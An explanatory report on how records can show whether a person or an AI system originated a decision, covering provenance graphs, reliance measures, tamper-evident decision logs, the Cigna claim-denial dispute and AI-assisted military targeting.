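
```
entity(chart)        // as it stood at 14:02
entity(first_plan)   // amoxicillin 1 g three times daily
entity(proposal)     // ceftriaxone 2 g daily
entity(order)        // ceftriaxone 2 g daily
agent(lind)
agent(system)        // version 3.2

activity(assess, 14:02, 14:04)
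wasAssociatedWith(assess, lind)
used(assess, chart)
wasGeneratedBy(first_plan, assess, 14:04)

activity(propose, 14:05, 14:05)
wasAssociatedWith(propose, system)
used(propose, chart)
wasGeneratedBy(proposal, propose, 14:05)

activity(decide, 14:05, 14:07)
wasAssociatedWith(decide, lind)
used(decide, first_plan)
used(decide, proposal)
wasGeneratedBy(order, decide, 14:07)
wasDerivedFrom(order, proposal)
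```

An investigator would trace this record backwards from the order. The order resulted from Lind's decision, which drew on her own plan and the proposal, and the order's content derives from the proposal. The other three histories produce different graphs. If Lind had chosen ceftriaxone 2 g first, "first_plan" would hold that dose and the last line would link the order to "first_plan". If she had formed no view beforehand, the graph would have no "first_plan". If she had doubled the dose, the proposal would read 1 g, and PROV could mark the order as a revision of the proposal.

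The last line is a claim that PROV does not check, so a programmer must decide when the software may write it. In this example the evidence for it is good, because the order matches the proposal and contradicts the first plan. PROV would also accept a graph that left out the first plan, since it defines how to record facts but not which facts are required. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* that PROV has no specific term for motives, so the stated reason has to go in as an extra note.

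The US Navy and King's College London applied provenance graphs to teams of people and autonomous vehicles. IMPACT, a prototype command system, lets one operator supervise several simulated vehicles, whereas today a single vehicle often needs several operators. The operator calls a "play", which gives a vehicle or group of vehicles its objectives. Different kinds of programs can export their histories into PROV, and other software can then reason over the combined graph. This suits a play because the operator may originate the objective while a planning program originates the route. But if the graph starts when the operator calls the play, it can't show whether she had a different play in mind.

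A later version, Allied IMPACT, allowed one person to supervise more than a dozen vehicles, and its developers demonstrated it at a 2018 exercise in Jervis Bay, Australia. *Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative* (2018) describes using PROV to trace the knock-on effects of an unexpected change in that system and automatically explain them to the supervisor. If a vehicle failed, for example, the links would lead to the plans that relied on it. The supervisor gets this history while there is still time to act on it.

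### Who decided whose ideas in an X-ray experiment

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of who proposed and who decided. It describes one scientist working with a team of AI agents at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, to map films of tiny particles, mainly semiconductor rods. A lead agent turned the scientist's instructions into tasks. Four specialist agents ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and produced live plots. The team worked for more than 50 hours over three sessions.

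The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents themselves. An AI model later labelled the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in these messages. It credited each idea to whoever raised it first, so an agent that passed on someone else's suggestion got no credit. It then linked ideas to decisions, decisions to code changes, and code changes to results. A link counted only if at least two of three separate checks by the model confirmed it.

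One chain of decisions began when the scientist noticed that measurement 460 seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent agreed and passed the question to the analysis agent, whose first script missed the peak. The analysis agent then looked at a plot, saw roughly where the peak was and wrote a second script that located it. The team then used the peak to guide measurements. A record of the final settings would have shown the new target and the agent that coded it, but not that the scientist had first noticed the peak.

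| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas decided by someone other than their proposer | 191 | 259 | 197 |
| Share of these decided by the scientist | 55% | 51% | 51% |
| Share of these decided by the lead agent | 35% | 41% | 44% |
| All decisions by the scientist | 178 | 216 | 163 |
| Share of the scientist's decisions that drew on others' input | 62% | 52% | 56% |

When one participant's idea went to another for a decision, the scientist made that decision slightly more than half the time. More than half of the scientist's decisions adopted an agent's idea or relied on an agent's finding or correction, and the lead agent was the most common source. An approval log would have listed all of those decisions under the scientist's name.

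The first three rows leave out ideas that the same participant proposed and decided, which were more than half of the ideas with a traceable decision. Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that the lead agent both proposed and decided 28% of all decided ideas in the first session, 33% in the second and 34% in the third. The scientist decided other participants' ideas less often, in 22% to 27% of the total. So the scientist made most of the decisions only among ideas that one participant proposed and another decided.

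Counting messages instead of ideas can reverse the answer to who supplied most of the ideas. The scientist wrote 58% to 72% of the messages whose main purpose was to propose something, but contributed only 20% to 21% of the individual ideas. The lead agent packed many ideas into long messages. In the third session, it wrote 42 messages that were mainly proposals, and the audit credited it with 283 ideas. A provenance record therefore has to store each option separately.

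Luthra and colleagues tested the audit by giving samples to people and to two models from another company. A human annotator confirmed every link in 18 of 21 correction chains but in only 8 of 13 decision chains. The two models confirmed 79% to 87% of the chains they checked in full or at random. When the researchers counted only decision chains that both models accepted, the share of all decisions drawing on someone else's input fell from 42–52% to 37–46%.

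People disagreed about the labels as well. Two annotators gave the same main purpose to 57% of 60 messages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (here about 19%), was 0.47. Such labels are good enough for estimating broad shares, but a tribunal should not base a finding about one disputed decision on them. It would be better for the system to label each proposal when someone makes it.

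All three sessions involved the same scientist at one instrument, so the percentages may not carry over to other teams. The transcripts also lack initial judgements, so when the scientist adopted an idea from the lead agent, nobody can tell whether the scientist had already thought of it.

### Why memory cannot replace the record

Instead of keeping such records, an employer could ask people later where their choices came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate such answers are. In the study, 184 adults thought of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each one. They had a chatbot to help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen, and said whether each idea and each sentence had come from them alone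 or with AI support.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. People did worst, scoring 37.7%, when the AI supplied the idea and they wrote it up themselves. Because there were only two possible answers, this score suggests that they often took the AI's idea for their own. Lind does much the same task when she accepts a drug the system proposes and then writes the reasoning into the notes in her own words.

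Asking people how sure they are would not help much. In that condition, their average confidence was about 80 out of 100, and barely higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Fewer than one in ten expected a memory test, so most had no reason to make a mental note, and a doctor on an ordinary shift has no reason to either. A doctor might remember one alarming patient far better than these volunteers remembered 40 ideas about everyday problems, but she is less likely to remember routine orders, and those may be the ones a reviewer asks about months later.

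*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) summarises one explanation, proposed by the psychologist Skulmowski, for why people under-report an AI's contribution. Help from an AI makes a task feel easier, so people overestimate their own ability. The AI's contribution then becomes less noticeable, much as a ghostwriter's does. If so, people would tend to overstate their own part, and asking more people would not cancel out the errors.

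People's accounts can differ from the log even on the same day. In *Who Shaped What?*, 20 image editors marked which parts they considered their own work, the AI's or shared, and then saw a map of their recorded activity. Afterwards, six reconsidered where an idea had come from or something they had overlooked. One had credited the AI with a set of buildings but, after reading the history, remembered giving opinions about them and decided they were shared work.

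One participant forgot making a request about a road and still credited the road to the AI after seeing the log. Another agreed that the map had captured "what I touched" but would not claim the details the AI had chosen. The map's scoring was part of the problem, because any edit that a participant started by painting over an area got the highest score, no matter how much of the result the AI designed.

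### Tamper-evidence, speed and privacy

A record is little use in a dispute if one side could have rewritten it. Solozobov's Decision Event Schema, a proposed standard format for logging automated decisions, deals with this through a hash chain. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and the slightest change to the file produces a different string. Each new record includes the previous record's hash before the system computes its own:

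hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes record 5, its hash will no longer match the one stored in record 6. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from record 5 onwards, so it helps to store copies of recent hashes with an outside party. Matching hashes also don't prove that an entry is true. If Lind looks at the proposal on a colleague's screen and then enters it as her initial judgement, the hashes will still match.

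Some facts, such as whether the patient recovered, arrive after the system has sealed the record. The schema puts them in a new record that refers to the old one, so reviewers can distinguish what people knew at the time from what they learned later.

Only ten items are compulsory in every record. They include a decision number, the type of logic used, the final output, the time, and whether a person overrode the system. If someone overrides a machine's decision, the record must also include the original output, the new output, the person who overrode it and the reason. But if the operator accepts the machine's output, a valid record need not name anyone, which is the reverse of the ordinary hospital log.

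The schema also has no dedicated field for an initial judgement. Like a pipeline record, it would therefore distinguish only the doubled dose from Lind's other histories. A hospital could store her first answer among the inputs, where the schema allows human contributions, but the hospital itself would have to make that entry compulsory.

Storage and speed depend on how much each record holds. Solozobov proposes three levels of detail:

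| Level | Estimated size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | The compulsory items |
| Sampled | 2–5 kilobytes | The case and a shortened account of the logic |
| Full | 5–20 kilobytes | All inputs, rules, links to other systems, quality measures and overrides |

A basic hash chain that handled about 130 records a second in earlier work might handle only 3 to 13 full records a second, while the fastest methods might handle tens of thousands. Solozobov extrapolated these estimates from published tests of other systems. The paper assesses whether the schema is feasible but reports no field trial, so nobody yet knows how the schema would perform in use.

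These limits look more than sufficient for decisions that a person approves. Three records a second is more than 10,000 an hour, and a hospital that logged 10,000 full records a day would need at most 200 megabytes of storage a day. Screenshots and scans would take far more. Speed is a constraint for systems that make thousands of decisions a second without human approval, such as those that screen card payments for fraud.

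Solozobov suggests saving space by keeping fuller records only for cases that exceed a risk threshold or in which the system has low confidence. But a system that is confidently wrong about a patient who seems routine would then leave the least detailed record. Each record includes its level of detail, so an auditor can still tell a deliberately short record from one that has lost information. For AI that EU law classes as high-risk, Solozobov recommends at least the middle level of detail for every decision.

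Protecting privacy can make a record less complete. By default, the schema replaces personal data with hashes and operators' names with pseudonyms. If the hospital still has the chart, a reviewer can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the system used, but nobody can read the chart from the hash. Hashing protects short values such as doses less well, because someone could hash every plausible dose and see which one matches. A log that no one can alter may also conflict with a person's legal right to have data erased. One solution is to keep the personal data encrypted outside the log and destroy the key when the data must be erased. The log can still be verified afterwards, but reviewers can no longer see the case as it was when the decision was made.

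Operators have privacy interests. A log of every page Lind opened, and for how long, could help her show that she had checked a proposal, but her manager could also use it to measure how fast she works. If staff expect that, they may open pages they don't read, and the log will lose its value as evidence. Solozobov accepts that people's habits would degrade the schema's fields over time, as they do other paperwork.

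### When one AI's output feeds another

Suppose one model summarises the chart and leaves out a penicillin allergy, and another reads the summary and proposes amoxicillin. A record that starts with the second model will correctly show it as the originator of the drug choice, but will omit the earlier step where the error began. Under the schema, each decision's record can therefore list the earlier decisions that fed into it, the systems that made them, and whether each served as an input, a constraint, an override or background. Investigators can then trace the error to the summary, as long as every organisation in the chain keeps compatible records.

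Checking each model separately might not reveal the problem. The summariser could pass its tests if allergies are rarely relevant to them, and the prescribing model could pass because it responds sensibly to whatever summary it gets. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, a position paper, argue that harm from such chains often belongs to the combination, so investigators need a record of the whole sequence. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions had been removed or neutralised:

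κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here p is the party, ω is the harm, τ is the actual sequence of events, and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence without that party's decisions. This κ is unrelated to Cohen's kappa.

Nobody can observe the second probability directly, and Hu and colleagues describe the quantity as a theoretical anchor. For software, investigators can approximate it by replaying the chain with one component swapped, for example using a summariser that keeps the allergy. This works only if the record holds the inputs and model version for every step. Investigators can't replay Lind's decision in the same way, because she has already seen the proposal.

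## How can the record show how much the human contributed?

If a hospital saves a few hundred of Dr Lind's decisions, each with her initial judgement, it can work out how often the proposals changed her answer and whether the changes improved it.

Suppose Lind has to decide whether each of 200 patients has pneumonia. She saves a yes or a no, sees the AI's answer and then gives her final one. The AI agrees with her initial judgement in 140 cases, and she keeps her answer in all of them. It differs in 60 cases, and she switches in 45. The numbers are invented, but any hospital with the right records could fill in its own:

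- Acceptance rate = (140 + 45) / 200 = 92.5%
- Switch rate = 45 / 60 = 75%
- Share of outcomes the AI changed = 45 / 200 = 22.5%

An auditor can see from the initial judgements that Lind originated 155 of the answers and the AI originated 45. Her acceptance rate would still be 70% if she had never switched answers.

The 22.5% is correct only if Lind would otherwise have kept her initial answer. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, so the hospital could have her answer some cases twice without seeing a proposal in between. If she reversed herself in 5% of those, she would probably have changed her answer in about three of the 60 disagreements even without a proposal.

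### Good switches and bad ones

To judge whether Lind was right to switch, the hospital also needs the correct answers, which might come from later scans. When she and the AI differ on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Suppose the AI was right in 30 of the 60 disagreements.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lind switched | 27 | 18 |
| Lind kept her answer | 3 | 12 |

Researchers use two rates to describe appropriate reliance:

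- Reliance when the AI is right = 27 / 30 = 90%
- Self-reliance when the AI is wrong = 12 / 30 = 40%

Some papers report the complements instead. In those terms, Lind's under-reliance is 10% and her over-reliance is 60%.

Her initial judgement was right in 30 of the disagreements and her final answer in 39, so nine more patients got a correct diagnosis. That is the net gain after subtracting 18 patients whom she had diagnosed correctly before the AI changed her mind. She still chose which cases to switch better than chance, since switching 45 at random would have left her with about 30 correct answers, no better than before.

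Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory to separate an operator's ability to tell good advice from bad from her general willingness to take it. They treat accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a tendency to accept. Lind's hit rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 60% give a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77.

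Real people often lean the other way. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When advice contradicted people, they adopted it only 34% of the time if it was correct, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so the typical participant was stubborn and not especially good at telling which advice to take.

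An operator's rates can also change from one case to the next. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had professional doctors each diagnose 30 written cases with a simulated AI. For each case, the doctors gave an initial judgement, saw the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower, and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Only about 20 doctors took part in each condition, but the differences are large. An auditor who pools a year of Lind's cases could easily miss a bad month that followed a long run of correct proposals.

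### Weight of advice

Doses, risk scores and other numbers don't fit a simple count of switches, because an operator can move part of the way towards a proposal. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, list the weight of advice, which measures this partial movement, among several measures of reliance. The usual formula is:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial judgement) / (proposal − initial judgement)

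In the earlier override, Lind had 1 g in mind, saw a proposal of 4 g and wrote 2 g. The weight of advice is (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 0.33, because she moved a third of the way towards the proposal. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored it, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

The formula is undefined when the proposal equals the initial judgement, since the denominator is zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are very close. If Lind first chose 1.0 g, the system proposed 1.1 g and she wrote 1.5 g for an unrelated reason, her weight of advice would be 5. Averages can also mislead, because a doctor who always moves halfway to the proposal has the same average, 0.5, as one who adopts half the proposals outright and ignores the rest. An auditor should therefore look at the individual values before averaging them.

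### When nobody recorded an initial judgement

A hospital whose logs lack initial judgements can still estimate how often its doctors switch if a comparable group judges the same cases without the AI. Suppose those unaided doctors give the AI's answer 70% of the time, which leaves 30% of their answers that could change. If doctors who see the proposals match them 92.5% of the time, the estimated switch rate is:

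(92.5 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 75%

Lind's own records gave the same figure. Berger and colleagues used this method for four of their ten datasets, in which different people had worked with and without the AI. They calculated the ratio for each case, then averaged the ratios separately for correct and wrong advice. Each case therefore counts equally, whether one in 20 unaided people disagreed with the AI or half of them did.

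They also had to decide how to score cases where everyone in the control group agreed with the AI. They set the acceptance rate to zero in these cases, which lowers the average, even though nobody could have switched to the AI's answer. They also used zero when people who saw the advice moved away from it. Another analyst could reasonably leave out the unanimous cases and get a higher average from the same data.

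The method works only if the two groups are alike, so the hospital should assign doctors to them at random. Even then, the result describes the group as a whole and can't show whether Lind switched in any particular case, or whether a few doctors did most of the switching.

### The responsibility quantification model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a single score for the human share of the outcome. By responsibility they mean causal contribution, which is separate from moral blame and legal liability. They ask how much uncertainty about the final action remains for someone who knows everything the system did, and they attribute that remainder to the human:

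Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- Z is the action finally carried out.
- Y₁ … Yₘ are the measurements the system collected.
- Yₐ is the system's analysis, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state of the world.
- Yₛ is the action the system selected.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable it is.
- H(Z | …) is the entropy that remains once the system's variables are known.

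Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result and Σ sums over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that never varies has an entropy of 0. When the proposal Y is yes-or-no and an operator makes the final choice X, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose half of the AI's proposals are "yes", and Lind follows both kinds 90% of the time. Her own answers are then evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. Given the proposal, the remaining entropy is:

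−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

| How often Lind's final answer matches the proposal | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 92.5%, as in the 200 cases | 38% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

Lind departed from the proposal in only 10% of the cases, but the human share is 47% because rare departures are hard to predict and so add a lot of entropy. A hospital board that saw "human share: 47%" in a report would almost certainly misread it as the share of cases Lind decided.

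Douer and Meyer applied the model to weapons that classify objects as targets or non-targets. They found that the human share falls as the system improves relative to the operator, and drops below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets. The share is the same whether the operator must authorise each engagement or can only veto it, because the operator in the model is perfectly rational and makes the same decision either way. Real operators tend to stick with the default, so their share may well differ between the two arrangements.

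### Calculated, measured and felt shares

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a system's classification. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped more for one group of students than for the other, so careful judgement alone could get about 69% right in the first group and 87% in the second. Each student worked with one system that was 69% accurate and one that was 87% accurate.

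The researchers calculated the share an ideal inspector would have and measured the actual share from the students' choices. They then asked each student three questions about their reliance on the system and combined the answers into a felt share from 1 to 7. A second experiment gave 30 students the harder task and two strong systems, one of which was so cautious that it flagged 65% of the good items as well as nearly every defective one.

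| Student's own ability | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between the calculated and measured shares, and 0.94 between the measured and felt shares. The model therefore ranked the conditions well, but a correlation doesn't measure how far apart the values are. When weak students used a strong system, their measured share was more than 30 points above the ideal. Their larger contribution made the results worse, because they overrated their own judgement and would have scored better by following the light.

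The students' sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. An operator who tells investigators after an accident that she was hardly responsible may therefore be expressing mainly her opinion of the software. The students were mostly engineering undergraduates at one university, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right, while few doctors or officers get such prompt feedback.

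### Where the entropy score misleads

If Lind ignored the patients and tossed a coin, her answers would be independent of the AI's and her human share would be 100%. The formula counts any variation in her answers that the AI's proposals can't predict as a human contribution, even if it comes from carelessness, fatigue or noise. If she always chose the opposite of the proposal, her share would be zero, because the proposal would predict her answer perfectly.

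Acceptance rate and human share also understate the contribution of someone who agrees with the AI independently. A colleague who never looks at the AI might reach the same answer in 185 of the 200 cases because both are usually right. Her acceptance rate would be 92.5%, like Lind's, and her human share would also be 38% if her disagreements were split evenly between "yes" and "no" proposals. But she would have originated every answer, and her switch rate would be zero.

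Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure a unique contribution, what the human adds beyond what the system would have done alone. The colleague does add little in that sense, and the score might help a hospital decide whether to pay for a human check. But it is a poor guide to who originated the choices, because the formula has no term for the initial judgement.

The score also assumes stable behaviour, so an auditor should start a new calculation whenever the software changes or an operator is still learning. The score is an average, and Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that nobody can calculate it for a single past event, because one outcome isn't enough to estimate the probabilities behind it.

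They offer two other measures for single events. The first estimates the operator's share of the information by comparing the probability implied by all the evidence with the probabilities implied by the system alone and by her own observations alone. In their example, the system's warning implies a 72% chance of a real signal, and the operator's own observation implies 1%. Combining them properly gives 8%, much closer to her figure, so her share is 79%. The second measure rates how reasonable her action was, given the combined estimate. Her decision to dismiss the warning gets the top score of 1, even though the signal turned out to be real.

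That has a clear advantage over counting errors because it doesn't blame an operator for bad luck. But someone would first have to turn everything Lind saw in the chart into a probability, and the 79% would describe an ideal doctor with her evidence rather than what Lind herself was thinking.

### Review times and the Cigna case

None of these rates proves that an approval was a rubber stamp. An operator might check every proposal carefully and accept them all because they were correct. Auditors therefore look for signs that the operator checked, starting with the time between when a proposal appeared and when the operator approved it.

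A very short review time is better evidence than a long one. If colleagues need at least 40 seconds to read a case and an operator approves it after two seconds, she didn't read it in that time, though she may have read it earlier. A long review time doesn't prove that she read the case carefully, and neither does a record that she opened the page.

The best-known dispute over review times concerns the American health insurer Cigna, whose PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks whether Cigna's policy covers a procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. Claims that don't fit go to a company doctor, who can sign the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that doctors were signing without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told them. Their investigation found more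 than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. One doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, according to Courthouse News.

At that speed, the 300,000 denials would have taken all the doctors together 100 hours, and the 60,000 would have taken one doctor 20 hours. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular claim. A doctor who looks at a list of 50 claims for a minute and submits them all also averages 1.2 seconds a claim. The patients suing Cigna allege that it denied claims in batches.

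In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and argues that it wouldn't support the patients' case anyway. Cigna describes PxDx as a way to speed up the approval of covered services, and says that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they signed. Nobody could read all of that in 1.2 seconds, so if Cigna's description is accurate, either the figure is wrong or doctors read a policy once and applied it to many similar claims.

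How long a review needs to take also depends on what the doctor has to decide. A doctor can check whether a code is on a list in a moment, but has to open the patient's file to judge whether that patient needed a test. The patients argue that Cigna owed them the second kind of review, and a time log can't show whether they're right.

Douer and Meyer's score wouldn't help here either, because every proposal that reaches a doctor through PxDx is a denial. If the doctors sign all of them, the formula divides zero by zero. If they refuse one in a thousand, the formula gives a human share of 100%, because proposals that never vary can't predict which one the doctors will refuse. To use the score, an auditor would have to include the claims that PxDx approved.

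In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but allowed claims for breach of duty and unfair competition to continue. Courthouse News reports that the judge also removed three patients from the case because Cigna said the algorithm had not evaluated their claims. Their ability to sue thus depended on Cigna's information about where their denials had come from.

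By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had not yet ruled on how long the doctors spent.

A company can also use time logs to make reviews shorter. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reported that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on coverage decisions. One of those doctors, Debby Day, said her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been catching mistakes in files nurses had prepared. In one, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. The proposals in her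 account came from people rather than software, but a doctor checking an AI's work would look just as slow on the same log.

### Accepted errors and planted errors

Time alone can't prove that a review was careful, so an auditor can also count how many wrong proposals the reviewer accepted. Lind accepted 18 of the 30 wrong proposals that contradicted her initial judgement. Without a record of her initial judgements, the auditor would have to count every wrong proposal, including those where she had already made the same mistake. If the AI was also wrong in 14 of the 140 cases where they agreed, the count would be 32 accepted errors out of 44, or 73%, although the AI had changed her answer in only 18.

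People and AI often make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it, and checked what a second person had answered without seeing the AI's advice. The second person had made the AI's mistake 53% of the time. Accepting a wrong proposal is therefore weak evidence that someone approved it without checking, unless a careful person would have caught the error.

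Another drawback of real errors is that the hospital may never find them. If Lind and the AI both wrongly conclude that a patient is healthy, the hospital might never order the scan that would reveal the mistake. A planted error avoids this problem because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. Dratsch's mammography experiment was a laboratory version of the same test, with 12 deliberately wrong suggestions.

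In a working hospital, the software would have to stop a planted error before it reached the patient. The operator must be able to open the evidence against the proposal, and colleagues should judge the same cases without any proposal to confirm that a careful reader gets them right. The planted errors should also resemble the system's real ones, because a doctor could catch every absurd proposal, such as a dose a hundred times too high, and still miss every plausible mistake.

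Small tests prove less than they seem to. Suppose an auditor plants ten errors and Lind accepts all ten. If p is her chance of catching any one of them, the probability that she misses all ten is (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p for which that probability is still at least 5% gives a 95% upper bound on her catch rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

So she might catch as many as one error in four and have missed all ten by chance. If she had caught one of the ten, the upper bound would rise to 39%. To show that her catch rate is below 5%, the auditor would have to plant 59 errors and see her accept every one. At one planted error per hundred cases, that would take 5,900 cases, almost 30 times as many as in Lind's example. Planting errors more often would take fewer cases, but she would soon learn to expect them.

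The calculation also assumes that Lind has the same chance of catching each error, independently of the others. If all ten errors were planted during one exhausting night shift, the result would reflect the conditions that night more than her usual performance. A hospital could instead plant ten errors each for 20 doctors over several months. If nobody caught any of the 200, the upper bound for the department's average catch rate would be about 1.5%. If the doctors caught half, the auditor would know the average fairly well, but ten errors per doctor would still be too few to easily tell the careful doctors from the careless ones.

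## What must armed forces record when AI proposes targets?

An auditor can calculate Dr Lind's switch rate only because her fictional hospital saved her initial judgements. Few organisations would do that unless rules required it. The main American, British and international rules on military AI call for commanders to exercise judgement and developers to document their systems, but none calls for a record of whether a person or a machine first proposed a target.

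### How a site becomes a target

American forces choose most of their targets through a cycle that the Pentagon's manual *Joint Targeting* divides into six phases. The commander sets objectives, and intelligence staff look for sites whose loss would help achieve them. They describe what each site is for, collect the evidence in an electronic folder and nominate the site as a target. Analysts then vet the target by checking the intelligence, and the command validates it by checking that a strike would serve the objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Planners work out which weapon would have the desired effect, a step called weaponeering. The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces to it, crews plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff go through much the same steps in minutes or hours.

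Palantir, an American data company, makes the Maven Smart System, which brings much of this work into one program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, cutting hours or days of work to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons during Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

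| Step | What people decide | What Maven can contribute | What a log of approvals would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Which sites to nominate | Points of interest | Whether an analyst or the software picked out the site |
| Vetting and validation | Whether the intelligence is sound and the strike lawful | The combined data under review | How old the data was, and which warnings staff saw |
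| Prioritisation | Which targets to strike first | A ranking | Which targets fell below the cut |
| Weaponeering | Which weapon to use | A match between weapon and target | Whether planners considered another weapon |
| Approval | Whether to strike | The list the commander approves | Everything above |

One strike can have several originators. An analyst may pick out the site, Maven may move it to the top of the list, and a planner may choose the missile.

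The first of these steps is easily blurred, as descriptions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, show. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a republished New York Times report, describes Claude as working with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, without directly creating targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Both descriptions could fit the same software. If an officer receives a list of points of interest and nominates the first one as a target, she has accepted a proposal, even if the software labels it only a point of interest.

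James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 since the war began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it a formal place in the defence budget. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

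That works out at about 340 targets a day. The total doesn't show how many Maven proposed, how many an analyst had already nominated, or how many proposals staff turned down. Nobody could calculate an acceptance rate from it, let alone a switch rate.

### What the rules already require

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It was issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person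 has selected. It calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

The directive's requirements all apply to weapons. A cruise missile that hits the coordinates its crew entered has worked as designed, even if planning software proposed those coordinates and they are the location of a school. Maven does not fire weapons, so a reviewer who follows the directive could examine the missile thoroughly and never look at the list its target came from.

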